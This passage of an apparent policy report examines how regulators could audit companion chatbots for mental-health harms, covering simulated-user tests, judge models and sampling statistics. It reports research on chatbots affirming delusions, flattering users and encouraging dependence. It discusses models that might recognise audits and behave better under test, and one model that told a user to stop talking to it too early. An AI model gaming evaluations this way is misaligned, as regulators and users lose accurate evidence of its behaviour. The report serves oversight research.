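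Kaplow also argues that people are more likely to follow the law when they can easily find out in advance what it requires, which favours rules. An engineer can test a chatbot against a two-turn deadline before release, but she can't test it for "reasonable care" until someone has decided what that means for a chatbot. By then the company may have replaced the model.

Kaplow treats the complexity of a law as a separate question from whether it is a rule or a standard, so choosing a rule does not by itself explain the length of the clause. New York's ban on flattering minors is also a rule, but it is so short that it forbids harmless compliments too. A court that applied the one-sentence standard carefully would also have to deal with split sessions, stored notes and fiction, but it would do so one case at a time, after the harm had happened.

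Fraser and colleagues want a standard that covers the whole relationship. They argue that the harm comes less from particular replies than from the power companies gain by supplying intimacy to millions of people. In many areas, the law places extra obligations on those who profit from other people's reliance on them. They conclude that companion chatbot providers should owe users a general duty of care, which would require them to take reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm and to act in users' best interests. They would keep specific rules for known dangers, but following those rules alone would not satisfy the duty.

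Fraser and colleagues expect companies to resist the duty because it leaves them unsure what they might be liable for. The United Kingdom set out to create a broad duty of care for online platforms, but similar pressure led it to adopt fairly specific rules that protect companies from liability if they comply. Fraser and colleagues suggest that existing legal ideas such as reasonableness could limit the duty instead, but leave the detailed design to later work. In the United States, a duty this open would also face the objection that it is too vague for a law that restricts speech.

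The main disagreement is over what compliance with the precise rules should prove. If compliance is a complete defence, providers will train their chatbots to pass the tests and do little else, but if it has no legal weight, the rules lose much of the certainty that justified the effort of writing them. A workable compromise is to let a breach of a precise rule establish liability by itself, and to treat compliance as evidence of care that other evidence can outweigh. American regulation of brokers already combines a broad duty with numerical guidelines in a similar way.

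Under the revised clause, the chatbot would give the man the evidence about smart meters in the same reply as his letter. The clause would not require it to ask what else might be keeping him awake, but a general duty of care might. That question could have brought up the trouble at work.

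## How can an auditor test a chatbot over a long conversation?

The revised clause on false health claims lets a regulator rely on test conversations, in which software plays the user. To run one, an auditor has to decide who the user is, where the user's messages come from, how to score the replies, how to summarise the conversation and how to check the scores. Any of these choices can change the result, sometimes by more than the difference between two competing chatbots.

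### One test from start to finish

Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health*, describe SIM-VAIL, a test that covers the whole process. It uses 30 user profiles, each combining one of five psychiatric vulnerabilities, such as depression, mania or psychosis, with one of six things a user might want, such as reassurance, approval for a risky plan or a close bond with the chatbot. They ran each profile three times against each of nine chatbots, for a total of 810 conversations.

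Petri, an open-source tool from Anthropic, generated the conversations by having one language model write the user's messages and react to the chatbot's replies. This model was instructed to stay in character and look for messages likely to make the chatbot fail, without directly asking for help with self-harm, violence or crime. A conversation ended when the model judged that the chatbot had failed, or after ten turns.

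A judge model then scored every reply from 1 to 10 on 13 kinds of mental health risk, such as validating a harmful belief or inviting dependence. The average score for concerning behaviour rose over the turns, most steeply for users with mania or psychosis. The increase doesn't show drift, because the simulated user was trying to make things worse. The stopping rule also affects the averages because it removes failed conversations, so the later turns come mostly from conversations in which the chatbot had not yet failed.

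The team sorted the conversations by how the risk changed from turn to turn. It stayed low, climbed gradually, jumped after the first turn and stayed high, or rose and then fell. A single average would hide most of these differences. An auditor can also report the "turn of flip", which *Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability* (2026) describes as the turn at which a model abandons its initial position. This number must be reported along with how many conversations never flipped. Otherwise a chatbot that flips once in 100 conversations, at turn 2, would look worse than one that always flips at turn 8.

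Finally, 27 clinicians rated a sample of the exchanges. Their ratings correlated at 0.49 with the judge model's and 0.41 with one another's. The judge model's ratings therefore predicted a clinician's ratings about as well as another clinician's did, though neither predicted them very well.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest average score for concerning behaviour, 1.02 out of 10, in an audit where Claude models also played the user and the judge. When GPT-5 took over both roles, Claude Sonnet 4.5's score rose to 1.9. Weilnhammer and colleagues conclude that it was still the safest, since the next-best chatbot had scored 3.02. But that score came from the audit with Claude models in both roles, so the comparison isn't quite fair.

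### Scripts, simulated users and real transcripts

A simulated user who reacts is only one possible source of test messages. The table compares it with the two main alternatives.

| Source of the user's messages | What the auditor controls | What it distorts |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed script | Every chatbot receives the same messages | The user takes no notice of the replies |
| Simulated user who reacts | The user's profile and aims | Each chatbot faces a different conversation, with a user who may not behave like a person |
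| Real transcript, continued by the chatbot under test | The whole history up to the reply | Another chatbot wrote the earlier replies, and the real user never answers the new one |

*The Psychogenic Machine* (Au Yeung, Dalmasso and colleagues, 2025) describes psychosis-bench, a set of 16 scripted conversations of 12 turns each. The user begins with loneliness or curiosity, develops a delusion, becomes certain of it and finally asks for help acting on it. The user states the delusion openly in half of the scripts and hides it behind plausible requests in the rest. The team tested eight models and scored each reply from 0, for challenging the delusion, to 2, for reinforcing it, and the average was 0.91. The models suggested that the user seek help in 37% of the turns where that was appropriate, and in 51 of the 128 conversations they never did. They did worse on the scripts with hidden delusions,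 so a test with only open statements would make a chatbot look safer than it is.

*Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (Archiwaranguprok, Albrecht and colleagues, 2025) started from 18 reported cases of serious harm, including suicides and a fatal shooting by police. GPT-5 varied the user's age, gender and income in each case to produce 2,160 scenarios. It also wrote all the user's messages in advance. Four models then replied to these messages, in conversations averaging about 18 turns. A judge model, GPT-5-mini, rated 53% of the replies as improving the user's situation and 37% as making it worse.

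In those conversations, GPT-5's share of helpful replies rose as the crisis deepened, from 76% at the first stage to 93% at the fourth, probably because the danger became more obvious. The trend in SIM-VAIL was the opposite, so whether replies improve or worsen over a conversation may depend as much on how the test user behaves as on the chatbot. GPT-5 also scored highest of the four chatbots, but it had written the test, and a smaller version of it had judged the replies.

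A script can also run over many days. In *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions*, Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues (2026) sent the same 30 messages, one a day, to 15 models. The scripted user is isolated and short of sleep, and slowly becomes psychotic. Four psychology students rated how clearly each reply recognised a clinical problem. Claude Haiku 4.5 recognised one on day 3 and told the user to stop talking to it, which the team considers premature. GPT-5.1 Instant consistently recognised the problem by day 21 but never suggested that the user step away. Four models, including Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, never recognised it. Each model had only one conversation, so a second run might have gone differently.

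The weakness of every script is that the user's next message is fixed, however well the chatbot replies. If a chatbot persuaded the man with the smart meter at turn 3 that the meter was harmless, the script would still have him moving his bed at turn 4.

An auditor can use a simulated user, which can respond when the chatbot gives a good reply. *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Ibrahim, Akbulut and colleagues, 2025) used one to test four models for 14 human-like behaviours, such as claiming feelings or a personal history. The test, AnthroBench, runs 960 five-turn conversations with each model. For most of the behaviours, more than half of the first appearances came after the first turn.

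This result shows how much a test of single replies would miss, but not that the behaviours become more frequent as a conversation goes on. If a behaviour had a constant 10% chance of appearing in each reply, about 76% of its first appearances in a five-turn conversation would still come after the first turn. Ibrahim and colleagues found better evidence of a build-up when they showed that a reply with one human-like behaviour made further ones more likely in the next turns.

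An auditor can also use simulated users to run matched conversations. Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Delusion*, gave each of their 30 invented users two versions of a 16-turn conversation. In both, the user becomes more distressed and eventually mentions self-harm or harming others, but the user is delusional in only one. GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 went along with the delusion in fewer than 5% of turns, while three small open models did so in 53–61%. Some models suggested getting help up to 4.5 times less often when the user was delusional. Since the distress was the same in both versions, the delusion probably caused the difference. An auditor could do the same for the man with the meter by adding a second user who sleeps just as badly but doesn't blame anything for it.

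An auditor can use real transcripts instead of inventing a user. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) uses 589 stretches of conversation, each up to 20 messages long, from 18 of the people who had donated their chat logs after being harmed. At each user message, the model under test writes a new reply to the original conversation up to that point. The software scores that reply and discards it, so the next test uses the original chatbot's answer.

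The original chatbots, mostly GPT-4o, showed behaviours linked to delusions in 86% of their replies, compared with 16% for GPT-5.4. But the team had picked these stretches of conversation because the original replies were bad. When GPT-4o answered the same messages again, its rate was 50%. About half of the apparent 71-point improvement therefore came from the selection, and possibly from differences between the app and the version the team tested. An auditor who builds a test from known failures should rerun the old model before crediting the new one with an improvement.

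### From a written code to 3,147 checks

A regulator with a written code can turn it into a test, as Huang and colleagues did for their benchmark, EUDAIMONIA. Their code has three principles: chatbots should be open about not being human, protect people's relationships with one another, and not prolong conversations for the sake of it. The code draws on meetings with more than 30 psychologists, advice from safety staff at AI companies and from attorneys in chatbot lawsuits, and earlier research.

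The team turned the principles into ten requirements that a judge can apply to a single reply, such as not offering unprompted flattery and not claiming a personal life. They dropped one, about suggesting new channels of communication, because they found no real conversation in which a chatbot broke it. They also left out the code's rules on excessive notifications and on supporting users' own time limits, because these concern the whole product or long-term use. The benchmark therefore doesn't cover the parts of the code that deal most directly with use over weeks or months.

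The test messages come from WildChat, a collection of conversations that ChatGPT users agreed to share in return for free access. The team used 322 real opening messages and 647 that language models produced by rewriting other real messages. Three older models answered each message, and any requirement that at least one of them broke became a check for that message, which gave 3,147 checks. Because at least one model had already broken a requirement on every message, the failure rates are higher than in ordinary use.

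Across 26 models, the share of failed checks ranged from 13.8% for Grok-4.7 to 67.3% for Grok-3, which is 19 months older. GPT-6 Astra failed 19.2% and Claude Opus 5.5 failed 28.6%. Letting a model reason longer before answering made almost no difference.

For later turns, the team found 229 real conversations in which ChatGPT's first reply broke no requirement but a later one did. They run from two to five turns and average less than two and a half. The team has withheld them so that no company can train a model on them. Grok-4.7 and GPT-6 Astra again had the lowest failure rates, failing 20.1% and 24.0% of checks. Both came out after the opening messages were public and so could have been trained on them, but their good results on the withheld conversations suggest that they didn't simply learn the published test.

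When Huang and colleagues paraphrased 18 of the messages, the verdict changed in 71 of 324 comparisons (about 22%), though some of these changes may reflect the randomness in any model's replies. The changes went in both directions about equally often, so they should mostly cancel out in an average over thousands of checks. But a regulator who wanted to fine a provider over one failed check would need to repeat that check several times.

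### Tests of 50 turns or more

Most of these tests are much shorter than the conversations that worry regulators. In *SPINE* (2026), a simulated user challenges a model for up to 25 turns, responding each time to the model's last reply. OpenAI's test of long conversations about suicide runs to 40 turns, according to Morrin and colleagues. Salmani and Lewis's 101-turn test is the longest with a simulated user, but it covers only two harmful requests.

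Moore and colleagues put up to 350 earlier messages from the same real conversation before the stretch they were testing. With all 350, the chatbot failed to discourage self-harm in 41.1% of cases where a user expressed suicidal thoughts, up from 30.0%. After allowing for how often the chatbot's earlier replies had already shown the same behaviour, each extra 100 messages raised the rate of delusion-linked behaviour by about four percentage points and of relationship-building, such as expressing romantic interest, by about six. Flattery didn't clearly change. The team did not release the longer histories because it could not reliably remove everything that might identify the users. A regulator who wanted a public test would have the same problem.

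Petri could in principle run longer conversations, but SIM-VAIL stopped at ten turns. Petri is designed to discover failures. Morrin and colleagues also describe Bloom, another Anthropic tool, which measures failures that are already known. An auditor could use Petri to find an unexpected pattern, such as a chatbot that gradually stops mentioning a user's family, and then use Bloom to measure it.

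Tests that run across several sessions mostly check whether the chatbot remembers things. *Momento* (2026) simulates a user whose goals and preferences change between sessions, and *ES-MemEval* (2026) follows 18 invented people through a series of emotional support sessions. Both test how well the chatbot uses its memory, but not whether the memory makes it more harmful. *REACH-LC* is closer to what a regulator needs because it would monitor safety over many sessions and record whether the system escalates in time, but it is still a proposal.

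An auditor could build a simple version from a script like the 30-day one. Two test accounts would send the same daily messages, one with persistent memory on and the other with it off. The accounts would have to use the provider's actual app. Weilnhammer and colleagues connected to the models directly and so tested them without the memory, standing instructions and extra safety filters that a provider may add.

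### Do simulated users behave like people?

Language models tend to play users who are too pleasant. In *Lost in Simulation* (2026), simulated users said "please", "thank you" or something similar in 39% of their turns, compared with 20% for people. This can change test results. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) reports that AI agents completed 64% of customer service tasks with human users, but up to 78% with simulated ones, who gave all the details at once and never became truly frustrated.

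Better instructions help make simulated users more realistic. Early simulated users in *VERA-MH* (2026), a test of how chatbots respond to mental health risks, wrote several polished paragraphs at a time and thanked the chatbot profusely. The team then told them to match their character's tone and to leave if the chatbot was no longer useful, and many left, apparently frustrated.

Asking people whether a simulated user seems real is a weak check. The clinicians in SIM-VAIL rated 80% of the exchanges as genuine or broadly plausible. But when Huang and colleagues showed participants pairs of messages, one real and one rewritten by a language model, the participants picked the real one only 29% of the time. Guessing would have given 50%, so the rewritten messages seemed more human than the real ones. It is safer to compare simulated and real messages on things an auditor can measure, such as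 length, politeness and how often users change the subject.

Unlike a polite simulated user, one built to provoke failures makes a chatbot fail more often than the public would, because few people try so persistently to make it fail. An auditor should report the resulting failure rate as evidence of what the chatbot can be led to do, not as the rate among the public.

### Do judge models agree with people?

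How closely judge models agree with people depends mostly on what they are judging. In *SycoEval-EM* (2026), a test that simulates emergency care, doctors and a panel of three judge models agreed almost perfectly on whether a chatbot had given in to a patient. The table compares this with other results. A value of 1 means perfect agreement in every study, but the studies use different statistics, so the fairest comparison is within a row.

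| Study | What they judged | Judge model and people | People with one another |
|---|---|---|---|
| *SycoEval-EM* | Giving in to the patient | 0.94–0.96 | 0.94 |
| Aquilina and colleagues | Suggesting professional or other help | 0.82 | 0.88 |
| Huang and colleagues | All requirements together | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| Weilnhammer and colleagues | Concerning behaviour in general | 0.49 | 0.41 |
| Huang and colleagues | Flattery | 0.44 | 0.76 |
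| Aquilina and colleagues | Dismissing the user's emotions | 0.31 | 0.27 |

Where people disagree, as they do about dismissed emotions, the problem is probably the definition, and a better judge model won't help much. People largely agreed about flattery, but the judge model's ratings didn't match theirs, so an inspector enforcing New York's or California's ban should have people check replies for flattery.

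Judge models can also miss things a chatbot fails to do. In *SycoEval-EM*, one doctor found that the chatbot had avoided the issue in 5% of conversations and the other found 11%, while the panel of judge models found none. Much of the trouble with the smart meter conversation was a similar omission, because the chatbot stopped mentioning the evidence. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), which compares a judge model with clinicians on VERA-MH, reports a starker disagreement. Most often when the two differed, the judge model's rating was high potential for harm and the clinician's was best practice.

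A narrower definition can make an unreliable measure usable. Raters in the 30-day test at first agreed barely better than chance on whether a model had told the user to disengage, because some counted any referral to a doctor. Sterna and colleagues then separated referrals from explicit advice to stop or cut down on chatbot use. On a sample of replies, two coders agreed 95% of the time on whether a reply gave that explicit advice.

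The choice of judge model can decide whether a provider passes. Huang and colleagues had three judge models score the same replies. Claude Opus 5.5 failed 28.5% of checks with Claude Opus 4.6 as the judge, 29.3% with Gemini 3.1 Pro and 41.2% with GPT-5.4. The three judges ranked the tested models in nearly the same order, so a regulator could use any of them to find the worst chatbots. But a legal limit of, say, 35% would be ambiguous unless the rule named the judge model and its instructions.

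Test designers also disagree about how much of the conversation the judge should read. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues withheld the earlier turns because a judge that has just read five bad replies may mark the sixth more harshly. But they gave it a description of the scenario that included the expected harm, which could bias it in the same way. Au Yeung and colleagues gave their judge the whole conversation so far.

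The judge needs to see the earlier turns to check a rule that the chatbot must return to the evidence within two turns, but not to check a rule against claiming to have feelings. An auditor can measure how much the earlier turns bias the judge by having it score the same sample of replies with and without them and comparing the scores.

### Could a chatbot recognise the test?

A model that recognised a test might behave better than it does with real users. *CompanionSafe* (2026), a test of companion chatbots, hides the purpose of the conversation and the scoring from the model under test. Weilnhammer and colleagues found no conversation in which a chatbot recognised that it was in an automated audit. This is only mildly reassuring, because a model could respond to the signs of a test without mentioning them. Keeping the questions secret stops a provider from training on them, but a new question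 can still look like a test.

A model is probably less likely to detect a test that uses real transcripts than one that uses invented users, although it might detect that the earlier replies don't sound like its own. The best check is to compare test results with what happens in live use, as OpenAI did when GPT-5.6 Sol's self-harm scores got worse.

### Do short tests predict long ones?

Huang and colleagues compared 15 models on opening messages and on the withheld conversations. The two rankings had a 0.73 correlation, so a model that did well on the first reply usually did well later. But there were large exceptions, such as Claude Opus 4.6, which fell from sixth place to fourteenth, mostly because it flattered users and imitated casual human speech far more often in the longer conversations. This drop happened within five turns, and a ranking could change more over 100 turns.

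In a smaller experiment, a simulated user continued 270 conversations for three more turns. If the first reply had broken a requirement, the model broke it again in 82% of cases. If the first reply had been clean, the model still broke the requirement later in 46% of cases. A failed first reply therefore predicted later failures fairly well, but a clean one was weak evidence that the model would keep meeting the requirement.

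Tests of similar behaviour can also contradict each other. Claude Sonnet 4 was the safest of the eight models on the 12-turn scripts of psychosis-bench, yet it was one of the four that never recognised the user's psychosis in the 30-day script. Besides being longer, the 30-day script has mild early signs and makes the chatbot itself part of the delusion. Still, a regulator who had approved the model based on the shorter test would have been badly misled about how it would perform on the longer one.

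*CompanionSafe* begins the comparison of short and long tests that Morrin and colleagues recommend. It uses 1,300 separate conversations at each of four lengths (one, three, five and seven turns) and counts a conversation as unsafe if the chatbot shows the harmful behaviour. Longer conversations therefore have more chances to fail, so an auditor would also need the failure rate at each turn.

A provider could run the same test at 5, 20 and 100 turns on several of its models. If the models ranked in the same order at each length, a regulator could use the five-turn test for routine checks and run the 100-turn test occasionally. Without such results, a short test can still catch chatbots that fail early, but passing it is weak evidence of how a chatbot will behave at turn 100.

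## How many conversations must an auditor examine?

A hypothetical rule allows a chatbot to affirm a user's delusion in no more than 0.15% of conversations, or three in every 2,000. An auditor can examine only a sample of conversations and must use it to decide whether the chatbot complies.

### Two thousand clean conversations

In the simplest case, the auditor picks conversations at random, the conversations are unrelated to one another, and she judges every one correctly. If the chatbot fails in 0.15% of conversations, the chance of finding no failures in 2,000 is 0.9985^2000, or about 5%, and the chance is smaller if the failure rate is higher. So if she finds no failures in 2,000 conversations, she can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.15%.

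Statisticians call the general version the rule of three. After *n* independent conversations with no failures:

95% upper bound on the failure rate ≈ 3/*n*

A European Commission guideline on product information for medicines uses the same rule. If none of 3,600 people who took a medicine had a particular reaction, the upper limit on the reaction's rate is one in 1,200. SIM-VAIL, the mental health test with simulated users, held only 90 conversations with each chatbot. Even if a chatbot had failed in none of them, its failure rate could have been as high as 3.3%, which is 22 times the limit here.

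The 95% means that a chatbot whose failure rate is at or above the limit would pass such an audit at most 5% of the time. It isn't the chance that this particular chatbot complies. An auditor needs about 3,160 conversations to tolerate one failure and about 4,200 to tolerate two. Before she starts, she has to decide how many failures to allow.

### Several conversations with the same person

The auditor might get her 2,000 conversations from 100 simulated users who each talk to the chatbot 20 times. If the chatbot handles one user's delusion well in the first conversation, it will probably do so in the other 19, so those tell her less than conversations with 19 new people would. The design effect measures how much information she loses:

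Design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ

Here *m* is the number of conversations per person. The correlation ρ is the share of the variation in results that lies between people rather than between one person's conversations, as *Intra-cluster correlation coefficients in primary care patients with type 2 diabetes* defines it for medical trials that assign whole clinics to a treatment. If ρ is 0.2:

Design effect = 1 + 19 × 0.2 = 4.8

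Effective sample = 2,000 / 4.8 ≈ 417

With 417 independent conversations, the upper bound is 0.72%, nearly five times the limit. To meet the limit, the auditor could hold 20 conversations each with 480 simulated users (9,600 in total), or one each with 2,000 users. Holding more conversations with the same 100 users would hardly help, because at this correlation any number of conversations with one user counts as at most five independent ones.

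An auditor can't estimate ρ from an audit without failures, because every result is the same. The auditor has to use earlier tests in which some conversations failed.

Related conversations can carry much less information than the same number of independent ones. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, calculated that the uncertainty on a reading test with several questions per passage was about three times what the usual formula gave, so nine questions carried roughly as much information as one independent question. Translations of the same script aren't independent either, so *Do Multi-Turn Conversational Capabilities Carry Over from Text to Speech?* (2026) treats all ten language versions of a conversation as one unit when it estimates uncertainty.

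The auditor also has to decide what her sample represents. *New Report*, from the American standards agency NIST, distinguishes a model's performance on a fixed set of questions from its performance on the wider population of similar questions. A legal limit for ordinary use concerns the wider population, so her margin of error has to account for how much the result could change if she had invented different users.

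### Mistakes by the judge model

Reading thousands of conversations is slow, so the auditor will probably have a judge model score them. In this example, the judge flags 90% of real failures (its sensitivity) and passes 99% of sound conversations (its specificity). The table shows what happens in a million conversations if the chatbot is exactly at the limit.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
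| Real failures | 1,350 | 150 | 1,500 |
| Sound conversations | 9,985 | 988,515 | 998,500 |
| All conversations | 11,335 | 988,665 | 1,000,000 |

Only about 12% of the flagged conversations are real failures. Real failures are so rare that most flags are false, as with the screen for one-sided attachment. The judge flags 1.13% of conversations, over seven times the true failure rate. It would flag about 20 in 2,000 conversations even if the chatbot were flawless.

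In 1978, Rogan and Gladen published a correction for this problem in medical screening, which *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies to judge models:

Corrected rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

With the numbers in the table, the formula recovers the true rate:

(0.011335 + 0.99 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.99 − 1) = 0.0015

The correction becomes unstable when the judge is little better than chance, because the denominator, Youden's *J*, is then close to zero. According to *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026), the variance of the corrected rate is proportional to 1/*J*², so halving *J* quadruples it.

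Here *J* is high, at 0.89, but the correction is still unstable because failures are so rare. It subtracts a false alarm rate of 1% from a flagged rate of 1.13%, so a tiny error in either rate can greatly change the result. If the auditor estimates the specificity at 99.1% instead of 99%, the corrected rate is 0.26% and the chatbot appears to break the rule. At 98.9% the corrected rate is 0.04%, and at 98.8% it is negative, which is impossible. *Estimating cutoff values for diagnostic tests to achieve target specificity* replaces negative estimates with zero. In an audit, that would give the chatbot a perfect score when the negative estimate was a sign of poor measurement.

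In a medical example from *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026), 5.3% of 225 pregnant women tested positive on a rapid HIV test. Correcting for the test's errors reduced the estimated rate to 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points, so the true rate could have been anywhere from zero to nearly 10%. Most of the uncertainty arose because the test's specificity was estimated from only 32 people without HIV.

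The auditor would need people to read about 38,000 sound conversations to know the judge's specificity to within 0.1 percentage points. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) builds this kind of uncertainty into the pass mark. If people have checked 1,000 sound conversations and the judge then scores 100,000 new ones, the chatbot passes under the paper's formula only if the judge flags fewer than about 0.61% of those 100,000. The judge would wrongly flag about 1% of a flawless chatbot's conversations, so that chatbot would almost certainly fail. The paper illustrates its method with a limit of 25%, where a few false alarms matter much less.

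For a limit as low as 0.15%, it takes less work to use the judge as a filter and have people read every conversation it flags. In about 2,220 conversations with a good chatbot, that means reading about 22. If none is a real failure, the upper bound is 3 / (0.9 × 2,220), or 0.15%. This assumes the judge catches 90% of failures; if it catches only half, the bound is 0.27%. Judge models can be especially bad at noticing omissions, so the auditor should check the judge's sensitivity on known failures of the kind the rule forbids.

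A larger sample can't correct for a poor choice of judge model. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) found that the usual standard errors in tests of safety and political ideology were 53–70% too small because they ignored the choice of judge model and the wording of its instructions. A larger sample also narrows the confidence interval, possibly around a wrong value. In other data, Messing found that the usual 95% intervals contained the true value less often as the sample grew.

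### Testing high-risk conversations separately

Failures are unlikely to be spread evenly. Suppose users show clear signs of delusion in 2% of conversations, and the chatbot fails in 7% of those but only 0.01% of the rest. Its overall failure rate is then

0.02 × 7% + 0.98 × 0.01% ≈ 0.15%

A random sample of 2,000 conversations would contain about 40 high-risk ones and about three failures. If the auditor instead tests 1,000 high-risk conversations and 1,000 others, she can expect about 70 failures, enough to see what they have in common. With these rates, this method, called stratified sampling, estimates the overall failure rate about as precisely as a random sample of 12,000. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) lists several recent methods for dividing tests among groups, including approximate Neyman allocation, which gives more tests to groups that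 are larger or have more variable results.

The auditor found 70 failures in 2,000 test conversations, a rate of 3.5%. This rate doesn't apply to ordinary use, where high-risk conversations are much rarer. To estimate the ordinary rate, the auditor has to weight each group's result by its share of real conversations, as in the sum above. Those shares must come from records of real use, because they can change the verdict. If high-risk conversations made up 4% of real conversations instead of 2%, the same test results would give an overall rate of 0.29%, almost twice the limit.

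Stratified sampling is better at finding a breach than at proving compliance. Ordinary conversations make up 98% of use, and even if all 1,000 in the sample are clean, the failure rate among ordinary conversations could still be 0.3%. The auditor would need to examine thousands of ordinary conversations to show that the overall rate is below 0.15%. A regulator could avoid this by setting a separate limit for high-risk conversations. With a limit of 5%, for example, 60 independent clean high-risk conversations would be enough to show compliance.

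*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports that some risky messages produce a harmful reply only after 10,000 or more attempts. It estimates these rates using importance sampling, which draws replies from a deliberately less safe model and reweights them by how likely the real model is to produce them. An auditor of a closed model would probably need the provider's help to calculate those weights.

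Auditors can also follow their hunches, using each result to decide what to try next. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) warn in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* that this approach can't measure average performance, because the auditor seeks out hard cases. The approach can show that a chatbot has a weakness, sometimes with as few as 20 observations, but a chatbot may pass because the auditor was weak.

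### Two wrong verdicts

An audit can pass a chatbot that breaks the rule or fail one that complies. Feng and colleagues guard mainly against the first error. They assume that the chatbot's failure rate is at or above the limit, and certify the chatbot only if the evidence is strong enough to reject that assumption.

The test of 2,000 clean conversations works in the same way, and it often fails good chatbots. A chatbot with a true failure rate of 0.05%, a third of the limit, would fail 63% of audits because of at least one bad conversation. A regulator could instead presume that the chatbot complies and require strong evidence of a breach. A chatbot exactly at the limit would average three failures in 2,000 conversations, and would have seven or more only about 3% of the time. The table shows how the same results lead to different verdicts.

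| Failures in 2,000 conversations | If the provider must prove compliance | If the regulator must prove a breach |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Pass | Pass |
| 1 to 6 | Fail | Pass |
| 7 or more | Fail | Fail |

If the regulator must prove a breach, a chatbot that fails twice as often as the law allows would pass about 61% of audits. The burden of proof therefore determines who bears the risk when the evidence is unclear.

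Regulators of radioactive sites face the same choice. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) publishes a manual, revised in July 2026, for showing that formerly contaminated sites are ready for release. The manual's Scenario B presumes that a site meets the release criteria until someone proves otherwise (EPA, 2025). Scenario A presumes that it does not. In guidance on materials and equipment, EPA (2015) notes that too little data makes a wrong rejection more likely under Scenario A and a wrong release more likely under Scenario B.

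The choice of who bears the burden of proof also affects how much data a provider wants to supply. With only 200 conversations, no result could prove compliance with a 0.15% limit, so a provider that had to prove compliance would have to pay for more. A provider that the law presumes compliant would benefit from keeping the sample small.

A larger sample reduces both risks. If the auditor examines about 6,100 conversations and allows up to four failures, a chatbot with a failure rate at the limit still passes only about 5% of the time, but one with a third of that rate passes 81% of the time.

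### Repeated checks and new versions

Suppose the auditor finds one failure in her 2,000 conversations and decides to continue to 3,160, the number that would have been enough if she had planned to allow one failure. A chatbot whose failure rate is exactly at the limit now has two chances to pass, and its probability of passing rises from 5% to about 7.6%. Each further extension raises that probability again. Zhou and colleagues note in their work on adaptive audits that someone who keeps checking an ordinary significance test will eventually get a significant result even if there is no real effect.

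Anytime-valid methods let the auditor check the results as often as she likes. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) explains them through a gambler who bets against a hypothesis in a game that is fair if the hypothesis is true. Here the hypothesis is that the chatbot fails in at least 0.15% of conversations. The auditor starts with an imaginary $1. Her balance grows by 0.1% after each clean conversation and falls by two-thirds after each failure. If the hypothesis is true, she doesn't gain on average, and the chance that she ever reaches $20 is at most 5%. She can therefore pass the chatbot as soon as her balance reaches $20. Without failures this takes about 3,000 conversations instead of 2,000, and each failure adds about 1,100.

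*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) uses a similar method to put an upper bound on the chance that the next session will contain a kind of failure testers haven't seen. This would help an auditor decide when to stop looking for new problems.

An auditor's verdict applies only to the version tested, which is a problem when the provider updates the model. If a provider submits 12 versions that are exactly at the limit, and each has a 5% chance of passing, there is a 46% chance that at least one passes. To keep that chance at 5%, the auditor would have to require about 3,650 clean conversations from each version.

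After a minor update, she could first run the same high-risk conversations through the old and new versions. Miller recommends comparing models on the same questions because this removes some of the variation that comes from the questions. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) also compares a model with itself to see how much results vary when nothing has changed, and sets in advance the largest difference that counts as no change. Without that limit, a provider could run a very small test, find no significant difference and present that as proof that the update was safe.

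The judge may also make different mistakes on the new version. In one of Fiedler's experiments, the same judge had a *J* of 0.53 on one model's answers to biology questions but only 0.18 on another's. In his worst case, correcting both models' scores with error rates from only one of them made the better model look worse, with high apparent confidence. People therefore need to label some of the new version's conversations before the auditor uses the judge to compare the two versions.

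## How can compliance be checked in real use while protecting privacy?

Tests with simulated users can show that a chatbot flatters people or asks them to stay, but not how many real users come to depend on it or how often real conversations resemble the test ones. A simulated user can talk to a chatbot every day for a month, but it can't lose sleep or lose touch with friends. Dependence can also take months to develop and involve several products. A teenager who talks to one companion chatbot after school and another at night looks like a moderate user to each provider.

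A regulator therefore needs evidence from real use, and much of that evidence is what people have told a chatbot in private. The table compares five ways to get this evidence.

| Evidence | What it can show | Who could select or falsify it |
|---|---|---|
| Provider's statistics | Rates among all users | The provider, which chooses the definitions and what to publish |
| Automated summaries | Patterns in conversations that nobody reads | The provider, which chooses the sample and the model that summarises it |
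| Donated transcripts | One person's whole history, even across providers | The donor, who can leave conversations out |
| Secure access for researchers | Answers to questions the provider hasn't asked | The provider, which controls the records |
| Incident reports | Rare, severe cases | The person reporting, or a provider that ignores reports |

Incident reports can alert a regulator to one terrible case but cannot show how common such cases are. They will probably also miss cases where the user likes what the chatbot is doing. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, found that Claude users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations that might distort their beliefs or take over their decisions.

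Of the five methods, only donated transcripts make it easy to study one person's chats across several companies, because she can download her history from each. But the donors in the studies of harmed users came forward because something had gone wrong. Researchers get a less biased sample if they recruit people before anyone knows the outcome, as OpenAI and MIT did for their month-long trial.

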